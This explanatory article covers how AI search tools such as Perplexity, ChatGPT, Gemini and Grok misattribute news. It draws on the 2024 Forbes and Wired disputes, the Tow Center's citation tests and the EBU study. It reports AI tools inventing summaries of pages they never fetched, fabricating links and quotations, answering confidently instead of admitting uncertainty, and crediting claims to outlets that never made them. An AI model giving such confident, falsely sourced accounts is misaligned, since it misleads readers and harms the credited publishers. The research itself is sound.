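# AI search engines and the misattribution of news: the case made by press researchers and publishers

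## How AI search tools cite news, and the 2024 reporting on Perplexity

AI search tools are chatbots and search features that look up web pages and write an answer from them, usually with links. Examples include ChatGPT's search feature, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results). A conventional search engine lists pages for people to read themselves, while an AI search tool reads pages for them, or appears to. Its links work as citations, presenting certain pages as the basis for the answer. For questions about current events, those pages are often news articles.

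Since 2024, reporters, journalism researchers and publishers have documented AI search citations that lead to the wrong article, the wrong publisher, a copy or a dead page. Misattribution means crediting words, facts or reporting to an article or publisher they did not come from. Critics also object that readers take a link as a sign of provenance, meaning who first reported something and who passed it on, but cannot tell a good citation from a bad one without opening the link.

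The argument drew wide attention in June 2024, when Forbes and the technology magazine Wired each accused Perplexity of taking their work. Perplexity is a San Francisco start-up that Aravind Srinivas co-founded in 2022.

### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, programs called crawlers automatically visit web pages and collect their content for an index, a large database. Mark Sullivan describes Perplexity's version of this process in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*.

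An AI search tool first determines whether to search the web. Live search takes time and computing power, so companies answer some questions from the model's training data alone. They do not disclose the rules for this choice, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), published in CJR by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University. If the tool does search, it retrieves pages that seem to match the question. A language model then writes an answer with the text of those pages as part of its input. In 2024, Perplexity took existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and trained them further to be "really good summarizers", Srinivas told O'Brien (2024) for *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business*, an Associated Press (AP) report. The tool also attaches links to the sentences or paragraphs of the answer.

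This process does not guarantee that a linked page supports the sentence that cites it. The model may base a sentence on a fetched page, on its training data, or on neither, and the link looks the same in each case.

Publishers have some control over which pages crawlers retrieve. A website can state which pages crawlers may visit in a file called robots.txt, a convention proposed in 1994 that crawlers follow voluntarily. Some sites also have their servers refuse requests from any program whose user agent (the name a program gives when it requests a page) is on a list.

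AI companies, however, distinguish automatic crawling from visits that a user prompts by asking about a page. OpenAI uses separate programs for the two, and its documentation says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to visits that users initiate. Perplexity says much the same about its own user-triggered visits, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, according to Search Engine Journal. TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots, counts any request for a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the reason. People can therefore disagree in good faith, as they did in 2024, about whether the same server log shows that a company broke its word.

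Blocking a crawler does not keep an article out of the answers either. Perplexity states on its help pages that it may still index a blocked page's domain, headline and a short factual summary. If the article has also been syndicated (republished with permission on another site, such as Yahoo News) or rewritten by a blogger, a tool that cannot fetch the original can fetch and cite that version instead.

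A publisher can instead sign a licensing deal, a contract under which an AI company pays for or gets access to its articles. The Financial Times, Axel Springer, the AP, Vox Media and The Atlantic had done so by June 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). A deal makes retrieval easier, but the model still has to write the answer and the tool has to link it correctly. The Tow Center tested eight tools in 2025 and reported in CJR that deals did not guarantee accurate citation.

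### Five questions to ask of a citation

Judging whether a citation is correct means asking several questions, and an invented example shows how their answers can differ. Suppose a small newspaper, the Marlow Courier, reveals that inspectors have closed a local bridge because of cracked bolts. A reader asks an AI search tool why the bridge is shut. The tool replies that inspectors found cracked bolts and that repairs will cost $4 million, and it gives one link, to Yahoo News.

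1. **Does the link work?** Yes. It opens a live page.
2. **Is it the right article?** Yes. The page carries the Courier's story about this bridge and this closure.
3. **Is it the original?** No. It is a syndicated copy, so the Courier loses the visit, and it loses the credit too unless the reader notices the byline.
4. **Does the page support the claim?** Only in part. A citation supports a claim when the cited page contains that claim. The bolts are on the page and the $4 million is not.
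5. **Did the tool use the page to write the answer?** No, as it happens. It worked from a blogger's summary, which included a guess at the cost, and attached the Yahoo link because the headline matched.

Anyone with a browser can check whether a link works, whether it leads to the right article and whether the article supports the claim. Finding the original may take some searching. It is much harder to establish whether the tool used the page, because the answer looks the same either way. That requires the company's internal records or the publisher's server logs, which show whether any program fetched the page at the time. Even the logs are not conclusive, since a tool can fetch a page and then ignore it, or use a copy stored weeks before.

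### Forbes and the drone story

On June 6, 2024, Forbes published a paywalled exclusive by Sarah Emerson and Rich Nieva on former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's secretive drone project. The month before, Perplexity had launched Pages, a feature that lets users turn search results into a public article, somewhat like a Wikipedia entry. Forbes staff were watching how other outlets picked up the exclusive when one staff member found a Perplexity page on the same subject. Randall Lane, the chief content officer of Forbes, told Editor & Publisher that the page's wording was very similar, with some fragments copied outright, and that it used an illustration from an earlier Forbes story about Schmidt.

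Accounts differ on whether the page credited Forbes. Lane said it gave Forbes no credit or mention, and O'Brien wrote that Perplexity had not cited the outlet. But John Paczkowski, a Forbes executive editor, wrote in an angry X post reproduced by Semafor that the page "cites us, and a few that reblogged us", in a way that was very easy to ignore. The Decoder's *It's perplexing how Perplexity's CEO feels about journalism and his own product* describes small logos that linked to the original articles and text that named no outlets, which probably explains the disagreement. The page had citations, but a reader could finish it without learning that Forbes had broken the story.

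The other logos made the problem worse because they linked to reports that, as Axios noted, were themselves rewrites of the Forbes story. A reader who glanced at the row of logos would have seen what looked like several outlets confirming one another, when they all relied on the same reporting. Forbes did not complain of dead links or wrong facts, and the Perplexity page may well have had working links to the right articles, with support for its claims. But it did badly at distinguishing the original report from copies and at making the credit visible, and a yes-or-no check of links would miss the visibility problem.

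Perplexity then promoted the story. It sent subscribers a push notification and produced an AI-generated podcast, neither of which credited Forbes, according to Lane. The podcast became a YouTube video that, Lane wrote, outranked everything Forbes had on the topic in Google search. Lane described this in a June 11 column, "Why Perplexity's Cynical Theft Represents Everything That Could Go Wrong With AI", which also reported similar treatment of a second Forbes story and of scoops from Bloomberg and CNBC. It is unclear who made the original page. Semafor attributed it to a Perplexity user, but Fast Company Middle East called it one of Perplexity's own. The answer affects who is to blame for the page, but hardly affects who is to blame for the notification, which Perplexity sent.

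Srinivas replied on X that Pages was a new feature with "rough edges", and agreed that sources should be easier to find and more prominent. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told Semafor that staff worked around the clock on a redesign, which went live in about a day. Srinivas told Fast Company Middle East that the update put attributions into the text of the generated article. He rejected the larger charge, telling O'Brien that Perplexity "never ripped off content from anybody" and was "more of an aggregator of information". He had also compared it to a journalist who writes "according to the New York Times". Lane answered that Perplexity called itself a search engine but was "acting like a media company" when it published a story only Forbes had reported.

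Two days after Lane's column, the Forbes general counsel, MariaRosa Cartolano, sent Srinivas a letter alleging "willful infringement" of copyright. Cartolano demanded that Perplexity remove the articles, hand over the advertising revenue it had earned from them, and promise in writing not to use Forbes content in this way again. Forbes asked for a reply within ten days.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, agreed that Perplexity should have credited Forbes near the top of the page, but thought the reaction was out of proportion. He argued that news outlets have rewritten each other's scoops for decades, and have mostly put up with it because a link sent readers back to the original.

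That is a fair description of the old bargain, in which publishers tolerated aggregation for the visitors it brought, but Perplexity brought Forbes and Wired very few. Lane acknowledged that the Perplexity page had sent Forbes some readers, though not many. Wired published its own figures later that month, and *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites*, an article on the technology site MacStories, quotes them. Perplexity sent wired.com 1,265 referrals in May 2024, and the article that gained most from them got 17 views. MacStories estimated that those referrals made up about 0.006% of Wired's traffic for the month.

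### What Robb Knight and Wired found in the logs

Wired's investigation overlapped with the work of Robb Knight, a web developer who had blocked AI companies' bots from a personal site, both in robots.txt and on the server. Knight published a post about the block and then asked Perplexity what the post was about. According to Knight's account, which Gruber (2024) reproduced, the reply was a "perfect summary" with details the tool could not have guessed. Knight found that the visitor had identified itself as what appeared to be an ordinary Chrome browser on Windows 10. It did not use the name Perplexity gave for its crawler, and it did not seem to come from the internet addresses Perplexity had published. MacStories had Knight install the same block and got the same result, while OpenAI's bot received an error message, as intended.

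Dhruv Mehrotra and Tim Marchman of Wired, who were already looking into Perplexity, took the test further. They created a new website, asked Perplexity to summarize it, and watched the server log. It immediately showed a visit from the same unlisted IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) that Knight had seen. They then searched the logs of Condé Nast, which owns Wired, and found at least 822 visits from that address to the company's sites in three months. A Condé Nast engineer called this a "massive undercount" because the company keeps only a fraction of its logs. Wired had blocked Perplexity's crawler earlier that year, according to Gizmodo.

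Wired observed the visits and their timing, and inferred that Perplexity "almost certainly" operated the machine, which ran on an Amazon server. The inference is strong because a brand-new site has almost no other visitors and the request came right after the prompt. The purpose of the 822 visits is less certain. They average about nine a day, which fits equally well with a crawler working through the archive or with users pasting in links to Wired articles and asking for summaries.

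In another test, more relevant to citations, Wired's reporters made a page containing only the sentence "I am a reporter with WIRED" and asked Perplexity to summarize it. According to ITC.ua, the tool produced a story about a girl named Amelia who follows a trail of glowing mushrooms through a magical forest. Wired found no sign in its logs that Perplexity had tried to open the page. The best explanation, though again an inference, seems to be that the model made up the story without reading the page.

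A few days earlier, O'Brien had reported for the AP that a Perplexity feature called Writing produced a 465-word article with made-up quotations from real people, including a former town official on Martha's Vineyard. Srinivas could reply that Writing was a "minor use case" that did not search the web. That would not explain the mushrooms, because the reporters had given the tool a page to read. In another test, a visit did arrive. Perplexity therefore opened the page only some of the time, and people relying on its summaries could not tell when it had, because only the server's owner could see the visits.

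Wired also prompted Perplexity with the headlines of its own articles, or with questions about their subjects. heise online's *Crawler without limits* reports that some of the answers paraphrased the articles closely, and that others summarized them inaccurately and with minimal attribution. One answer falsely stated that Wired had reported a crime by a specific California police officer. This kind of misattribution is especially damaging because it harms the officer in Wired's name. Another answer, about a drone story, cited a 13-year-old article, which was the wrong source even if the link worked.

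These answers are also observations, which anyone can check against the articles. Wired also inferred how Perplexity obtained the contents of articles it was not supposed to access, and its case here is weaker. Albergotti (2024), in *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers*, points out that sites across the web, including Reddit, quote and summarize Wired stories, so Perplexity could have picked up their substance without visiting Wired. Wired's own article alluded to this possibility.

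The same doubt applies to Wired's follow-up of June 24. After the investigation came out, Marchman asked three chatbots about it. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude guessed at its subject and noted that they had no access to the article. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quotes Marchman as writing that Perplexity returned 287 words closely summarizing the investigation's conclusions and evidence. Perplexity may have drawn on the article itself or on one of the write-ups that quoted it at length.

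Forbes and Condé Nast were parties to this dispute as well as sources on it. Forbes was asking for money. In July Condé Nast also sent Perplexity a letter, accusing it of plagiarism and demanding that it stop using Condé Nast content in its answers, according to Engadget's *Condé Nast has reportedly accused AI search startup Perplexity of plagiarism*. Their examples therefore deserve some caution, since neither publisher had a motive to publish the answers Perplexity got right, and a handful of striking failures can't establish an error rate. The log evidence depends less on trusting the publishers, because Knight reached the same finding before Wired published, and Perplexity took for granted in its later explanations that the visits had happened.

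### Perplexity's explanations and its publisher programme

Srinivas first told Wired that its reporters had "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding of how Perplexity and the Internet work". Gizmodo noted that he did not directly dispute the findings. He then told Fast Company Middle East in a telephone interview that the crawler Wired had identified belonged to another company, which supplied Perplexity with crawling and indexing services. He said a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from naming it. Asked whether Perplexity had told that company to stop crawling Wired, he said "It's complicated", and added that the robots.txt convention is "not a legal framework".

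Srinivas suggested that Wired had written prompts to provoke the false answers and that normal users would not see such results. "We have never said that we have never hallucinated," he said. His objection to the prompts is somewhat convincing for the one-sentence test page, but much less so for the headline tests, because people ordinarily use search tools to ask what a story says by pasting in its headline.

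By the end of July, Perplexity was giving a different explanation. Shevelenko told Albergotti that the company used one IP address to crawl the web on its own initiative. When a user pasted in a link, a separate process fetched the page from other addresses, and Perplexity did not regard this as crawling. Both explanations can be true if an outside supplier was fetching pages for users, but neither man said so. Shevelenko's version fits the tests with pasted links well. It also amounts to conceding the site owners' main complaint, that text they had closed to Perplexity's bots ended up in its answers. After Wired's article, the company stopped Perplexity from fetching pasted links to sites whose owners had asked crawlers to stay away.

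Amazon, whose servers hosted the address, confirmed in late June that it was assessing Wired's information, as Hadero (2024), in *Amazon is reviewing reports that Perplexity AI is scraping online news content*, reported for the AP. Shevelenko later said that Amazon had quickly found no crawling without permission. Amazon did not respond when Albergotti asked, so the outcome rests on Perplexity's word. (Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, is an investor in Perplexity.)

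Srinivas later told an interviewer that Perplexity respected robots.txt and used "third-party data providers for anything that doesn't allow us to scrape", a remark that Pixel Envy's *The Carelessness of Perplexity* criticizes in detail. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues, engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, renewed the accusation that Perplexity disguised its crawlers when they were blocked (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*). Several publishers, including the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, have since sued Perplexity (Fortune, 2025).

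Perplexity also offered to share revenue with publishers. Shevelenko said the company had been planning this before Forbes complained, and was about a month from announcing it when the coverage led four or five publishers to hold back. The Perplexity Publishers Program began on July 30, 2024, with members including Time, Fortune and Der Spiegel. Perplexity promised them a double-digit percentage of certain advertising revenue but did not publish the exact rate.

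A member publisher earns a share of ad revenue when Perplexity cites one of its pages in an answer that carries an advertisement, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue*. If Perplexity instead cites a syndicated copy or a rewrite on another site, the newsroom that did the reporting earns nothing from that answer, however much of its work the answer contains. In August 2025, Perplexity added a subscription called Comet Plus, with 80% of the revenue going to participating publishers and $42.5 million set aside at the start, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025).

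## The researchers' case: the Tow Center's tests of 2024 and 2025

The examples from Forbes and Wired did not show how often AI search tools misattribute news, which researchers at the Tow Center tried to measure. In November 2024 and again in early 2025, they gave AI search tools passages from published news articles and asked where each one came from. Each question had one right answer, so the results were fairly easy to mark.

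### ChatGPT search in November 2024

OpenAI had recently launched ChatGPT search, saying it had "collaborated extensively with the news industry". The Tow Center chose 20 publishers, some that had deals with OpenAI, some that were suing it and some that were doing neither, and took quotes from ten articles by each. It used only quotes that brought up the source article in the top three results when pasted into Google or Bing. A fully correct answer gave the right publisher, date and URL.

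ChatGPT gave partly or wholly wrong answers for 153 of the 200 quotes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). It signalled doubt in only seven answers, by using words such as "might" or saying it couldn't locate the article.

Forty of the quotes came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, so some failures were to be expected. But even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it still got at least 113 of the other 160 wrong, or 71%.

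In one case, ChatGPT credited a quote from a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to an article that Time had published ten days earlier about what Donald Trump's election win meant for LGBTQ+ rights. More than a third of the 200 answers contained incorrect citations of this kind.

Another quote came from a New York Times feature on an endangered whale species. The Times was suing OpenAI and had blocked all its crawlers. ChatGPT cited the site DMS Retail, which had copied the whole article without naming the Times. This error is harder for a reader to catch than the first. Anyone who opened the Time link could have seen that the quote wasn't there, but the DMS Retail page did contain it.

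ChatGPT also cited a syndicated copy of an MIT Technology Review article on the site Government Technology. MIT Technology Review allows OpenAI's crawler, so blocking can't explain the citation. The magazine's editor in chief, Mat Honan, told the researchers that he had also seen AI tools cite rewritten versions of stories elsewhere, and that publishers had "so little recourse".

The researchers also found that repeating a question usually changed the answer. Asked about a Washington Post quote, ChatGPT first credited the New York Times, gave the wrong date and attached no source. The second time, it named the right article and linked to it. Columbia Journalism Review attributes this to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT did not search the web the first time, since AI search tools do not search for every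 question and the first answer had no source attached.

### Eight tools in early 2025

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center ran a larger test to see whether the problem went beyond ChatGPT. They tested eight tools: ChatGPT search, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, the Chinese company DeepSeek's search tool, and two versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

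The researchers again used 20 publishers and ten articles from each, which made 200 excerpts per tool and 1,600 queries in all. They picked the articles at random, then chose by hand excerpts for which Google returned the original article within its first three results. According to the newsletter post *AI search engines are mostly wrong*, they asked each tool "what is the headline, original publisher, publication date, and URL" of the article the excerpt came from.

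Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar graded the article, publisher and URL in each answer by hand. An answer was "correct" if all three were right, "correct but incomplete" if what it gave was right but something was missing, "partially incorrect" if it mixed right and wrong items, and "completely incorrect" if all three were wrong or missing. They used "not provided" when a tool gave no information, and separately flagged publishers that disallowed the tool's crawler.

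Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

### Few refusals, and the paradox of the paid tools

ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, hedged in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. All the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge that they couldn't find the right one.

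Copilot's results show why an error rate can mislead on its own. The technology site TechSpot reports that Copilot declined 104 of the 200 queries and answered the other 96, with 16 answers completely correct, 14 partly correct and 66 completely incorrect. TechSpot calls this roughly 70% inaccurate, which is true of the questions Copilot answered. As a share of all 200 queries, the error rate is 33%, or 40% if partly correct answers also count as wrong. By this measure, Copilot did about as well as Perplexity, the best tool in the study at 37%, even though it got only 16 excerpts fully right.

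Refusals also explain an odd result about paid tools. Perplexity Pro cost $20 a month and Grok 3 cost $40. Both gave more correct answers than the free versions, and both also gave more incorrect ones. An invented example with 100 questions shows how this can happen:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tool | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Paid tool | 46 | 48 | 6 |

The paid tool answers 19 questions that the free tool declines, and gets six right and 13 wrong. The six extra correct leads may help someone who checks every answer, but the 13 extra errors probably matter more to someone who pastes the answer into an article.

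The study compared only two pairs of tools, and one of those pairs, Grok 2 and Grok 3, consisted of different model generations, so the study can't establish that paying for a tool makes rash answers more likely. Still, its results are a reason not to treat a subscription price as a sign of reliable citations.

### Blocked publishers, invented links and copies

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar expected the tools to decline questions about publishers that had blocked their crawlers. ChatGPT tried to answer anyway. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025), it was given 70 queries about such publishers and produced three fully correct answers, four partial ones and 63 that were partly or wholly wrong. Gemini declined 25 of 100 such queries, got 73 partly or wholly wrong and gave partial answers to the other two.

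These counts also help show how much of ChatGPT's error rate was due to blocking. If 63 of its 134 wrong answers concerned publishers that blocked it, the other 71 concerned publishers that didn't. That is 71 wrong out of 130, or about 55%, against 90% for the blocked publishers. Blocking evidently made matters worse, but ChatGPT still failed on more than half of the articles it was allowed to visit. Gemini's record also counts against blocking as the main explanation, because ten of the 20 publishers allowed its crawler and it gave just one completely correct answer in the whole test. (It also declined some questions because the excerpt seemed to be about politics.)

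The researchers had the opposite worry about Perplexity, which correctly identified articles it should not have been able to access. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine disallowed Perplexity's crawlers and had no formal relationship with the company.

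Plagiarism Today considers it "clear" that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar say only that it may have been, and their caution seems right. A score of ten out of ten is suspicious, especially after Wired's 2024 log evidence, but here too Perplexity could have drawn on other public pages that referred to the articles. Neither the magazine nor Perplexity answered the researchers' request for comment.

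Many of the links also failed to lead to the article. Grok 3's citations led to error pages in 154 of 200 cases, and more than half of Gemini's responses contained broken or fabricated URLs. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's homepage instead of the article. Grok 3 often gave a made-up URL for an article it had identified correctly, and a reader could still have found that story by searching for the headline.

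Readers could not recover so easily from DeepSeek's errors, because it credited 115 of the 200 excerpts to the wrong source.

Some links worked but led to copies. Although the Texas Tribune was a Perplexity partner, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of its articles for three of ten excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today story on Yahoo News.

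### What licensing deals did for accuracy

The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI. ChatGPT correctly identified one of the ten Chronicle excerpts, and it gave no URL for that one. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT had also frequently cited the New York Post and The Atlantic inaccurately, though both had deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers.

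Time had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately, but no tool from either company got all ten Time excerpts right. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to present the magazine's content accurately but had not committed to 100% accuracy.

One clear failure is enough to show that a deal does not guarantee accurate citation, but ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show whether deals help at all. If ChatGPT could identify 40% of Chronicle articles, it would still, by chance, identify no more than one of ten excerpts in about one test out of twenty. Publishers also differ in ways unrelated to deals, such as how often other sites reprint their work. A fair test would need many more excerpts and would have to compare partners with similar publishers that had no deal.

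### How much weight the 60% figure can bear

The 60% figure is an average of eight very different tools, and Grok 3's 94% raises it. Each tool received the same number of queries, so if the average was exactly 60%, the other seven tools averaged (8 × 60 − 94) ÷ 7, or about 55%. That is still a poor result, so the broad finding doesn't depend on one bad product.

The average also does not show the error rate a typical user would have encountered, because it counts every tool equally, regardless of how many people used it. Two versions of Grok and two of Perplexity make up half of the tools tested. OpenAI told the researchers that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and ChatGPT's error rate was 67%, so an average weighted by use might well have been higher than 60%.

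The figure also counts a response with the right article and a dead link as wrong, just like one that gets everything wrong. This makes little difference for ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that 28% of ChatGPT's responses were completely correct and 57% completely incorrect, so about 114 of its 134 wrong answers got nothing right. Bad links may account for much more of Grok 3's total, since its links led to 154 error pages.

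Chance also affects the error rates. With 200 queries, Perplexity's rate of 37% has a margin of about 7 percentage points, so its true rate on similar excerpts could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 44%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the standard formula treats the 200 excerpts as independent. They came in groups of ten from the same publisher, and a tool that can find one National Geographic article can probably find the others. The gap between Perplexity and Grok 3 is still too large to be explained by chance, but it would be unwise to rank tools that scored within a few points of each other.

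Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar ran each query once, and they warn that repeating it would probably produce different outputs. This is a bigger problem for the individual examples than for the totals. A striking error may not recur on the next attempt, as the second Washington Post answer shows, but across 200 queries new errors would offset at least some of the corrections.

ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 153 in 2024 to 134 in 2025, but the two tests used different scoring, so the fall does not by itself show progress. According to the notes to the Tow Center's published data, *Evaluating OpenAI Search Functionality*, an answer in 2024 earned one point each for the publisher, the date and the URL. In 2025 the researchers asked for the date but did not score it, so an answer with the right article and the wrong date, which would have failed in 2024, could pass. The number of excerpts from publishers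 that blocked ChatGPT also rose, from 40 to 70, which would have lowered its score.

### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the 2024 results by saying that misattribution was hard to address without "the data and methodology that the Tow Center withheld", and called the study "an atypical test of our product". The Tow Center answered that it had described its methods and observations to OpenAI, but acknowledged that it had not shared the data before publication.

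OpenAI's complaint about the data was reasonable at the time, because it is hard to investigate 153 errors without seeing them. It is weaker now that the Tow Center has published the 2024 data, including every prompt and answer, a link to each ChatGPT conversation, and the source article's rank on Google and Bing. When the researchers approached OpenAI about the 2025 study, it sent a nearly identical statement about supporting publishers and did not address the specific findings. Microsoft replied only that it respects robots.txt. The other companies did not respond to the researchers, and xAI, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not immediately comment when Fortune contacted them for *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025).

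The complaint that the test was atypical is stronger. Most people probably don't use ChatGPT to trace block quotes, and Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar accept that their design "may not reflect typical user behavior". Their defense is that an ordinary search engine does the task easily. That is a good reason to expect a product sold as a search tool to do it too, and it shows that the sources could be found.

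However, the test isn't a fair comparison between Google and the AI tools, because the researchers discarded any excerpt that Google couldn't trace. Using only excerpts that ChatGPT could trace would have favored ChatGPT in the same way.

Their stronger defence is that they did not expect the tools to answer everything, only to decline or express uncertainty when they couldn't find the source. This applies however unusual the question is. Someone who is told that a reader's letter came from Time has no reason to keep looking, whereas a reply of "I couldn't find this article" wastes a few seconds and leaves them free to try Google. The prompt did ask for four specific details without saying that "I don't know" was acceptable, and the tools might have declined more often if it had. But people who use search tools rarely add such a line, so a tool that needs it will mislead most of them.

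### From tracing quotes to asking about the news

Some people do need to trace quotes, including students, fact-checkers and anyone who sees a paragraph from an article in a screenshot. The tests measured how well these tools do that, and in early 2025 most of them were unfit for the job.

Someone who asks an everyday question, such as why a bridge is shut, doesn't give the tool a passage to match, as the Tow Center did. The tool can choose among many pages that might answer the question and cite the one it used. That task is easier in some respects, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary news answers are wrong or carry a bad citation. The Tow Center also didn't test whether cited pages support the claims in an answer, since it asked only where a passage came from.

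Later work on everyday questions suggests that chatbots can answer accurately about the news without crediting the newsroom that reported it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots in February 2026, and the best systems got over 90% right in multiple-choice form. In another study, which Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) summarized in March, ChatGPT covered a newsroom's distinctive content in 54% of responses but "almost never credited the originating newsroom".

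Chatbots can also get everyday questions wrong in a way that the Tow Center's quote-tracing tests were not designed to detect. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center argued in Columbia Journalism Review that the model was unlikely to have been retrained so quickly, and that ChatGPT had probably failed to search the first time.

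The 2025 scores are for the products as of that February, when Grok 3 was still in beta. Howard told the researchers at the time, "Today is the worst that the product will ever be." The Tow Center does not seem to have repeated the test on 2026 models. Columbia Journalism Review's list of Chandrasekar's articles through October 2026 includes pieces on AI browsers, chatbot memory and licensing deals, but no new quote-tracing test.

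## The publishers' case: citations that lend a false look of provenance

The Tow Center measured how often AI search tools name the wrong source. Publishers also object to what a source's name does for an answer that hasn't earned it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Readers take the name of a news brand as a sign that someone reported a claim and checked it.
2. AI search tools attach the name whether or not the brand's article supports the claim.
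3. Few readers open the link, so few find out.
4. The answer therefore gains trust it has not earned, and when it turns out to be wrong, the publisher gets some of the blame.

Suppose the tool that answered the question about Marlow's bridge had written that, according to the Marlow Courier, repairs would cost $4 million, when the Courier had never printed a figure. Readers who know the paper would be more likely to believe the number, and if the real cost came to $1 million, some would think the Courier had got it wrong.

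The conclusion depends on how readers behave as well as what the tools do. If readers ignored brands, a false credit would add little to an answer's credibility, and if most readers opened the links, they would often catch the error. The evidence about the tools is much stronger than the evidence about readers.

### What 22 broadcasters found

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested whether cited pages support the claims in news answers. The EBU published the results in October 2025 in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Earlier that year, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for sourcing, accuracy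 and other qualities.

They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. The rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Since each tool gave about a quarter of the answers, Gemini accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing problems, and the other three tools average about 18%.

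The 31% also includes problems that have little to do with false provenance. For example, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page. Such an answer is hard to check, but it doesn't gain credibility from a publisher unless it names one. More relevantly, 54% of Gemini's answers made sourcing claims that were incorrect or impossible to verify. Typically, Gemini wrote something like "according to RTVE and other sources" and linked to a different organization or to nothing. None of the other tools did this in more than 4% of answers.

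However, Gemini was about as accurate as its rivals. Each of the four tools had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers, so at least half of Gemini's answers had a serious sourcing problem without a serious accuracy problem. This supports the publishers' view that provenance is a separate problem, which more accurate answers won't necessarily fix.

The other tools also cited pages that did not contain the claims. Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, the news programme of the German broadcaster ARD, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the linked Tagesschau page contains no such description. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF detailed figures on China's exports, many of which were in neither of the two sources it cited.

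Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, calls such links "ceremonial citations", meaning references "added to create an impression of thorough research" that don't support the claims. When Yle asked who the Pope was in May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited the Wikipedia page about Yle. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. The others included articles on Dutch power plants, first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak.

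The term is a good description of how these links look, but it suggests a purpose that the study doesn't establish. The tools may have attached pages simply because the domain matched the broadcaster named in the prompt.

### Gemini's answer about the Los Angeles fires

On June 3, 2025, the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini replied that the specific causes were not all known, but that "CBC News reports highlight" how climate change contributed. It introduced a list of factors with "according to CBC News" and a closing point about human-caused climate change with "CBC News emphasizes." None of the answer's five links led to CBC; they went to NPR, the research group World Weather Attribution, a wildfire guide, Britannica and PBS.

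The claim about climate change may well be true, and the NPR link beside it led to a story on that subject. The error was in the name, so someone who checked only whether the link worked and supported the claim might have missed it.

Gemini also attributed opinions to CBC. CBC's evaluators could find no source for these statements other than interviews with experts. A broadcaster that interviews a climate scientist is reporting that scientist's view, but the wording "CBC News emphasizes" presents the view as CBC's own. Viewers who already suspect CBC of bias would take the sentence as confirmation, though CBC never wrote it.

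The prompt may have contributed to the error. It began "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the other broadcasters' prompts began the same way, with their own names. The EBU acknowledges that Gemini may have been following the wording of this instruction but not its substance. The 54% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Gemini would have falsely credited a broadcaster if asked only about the fires. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the other three tools got the same instruction and rarely responded this way, and "where possible" left Gemini free not to mention CBC.

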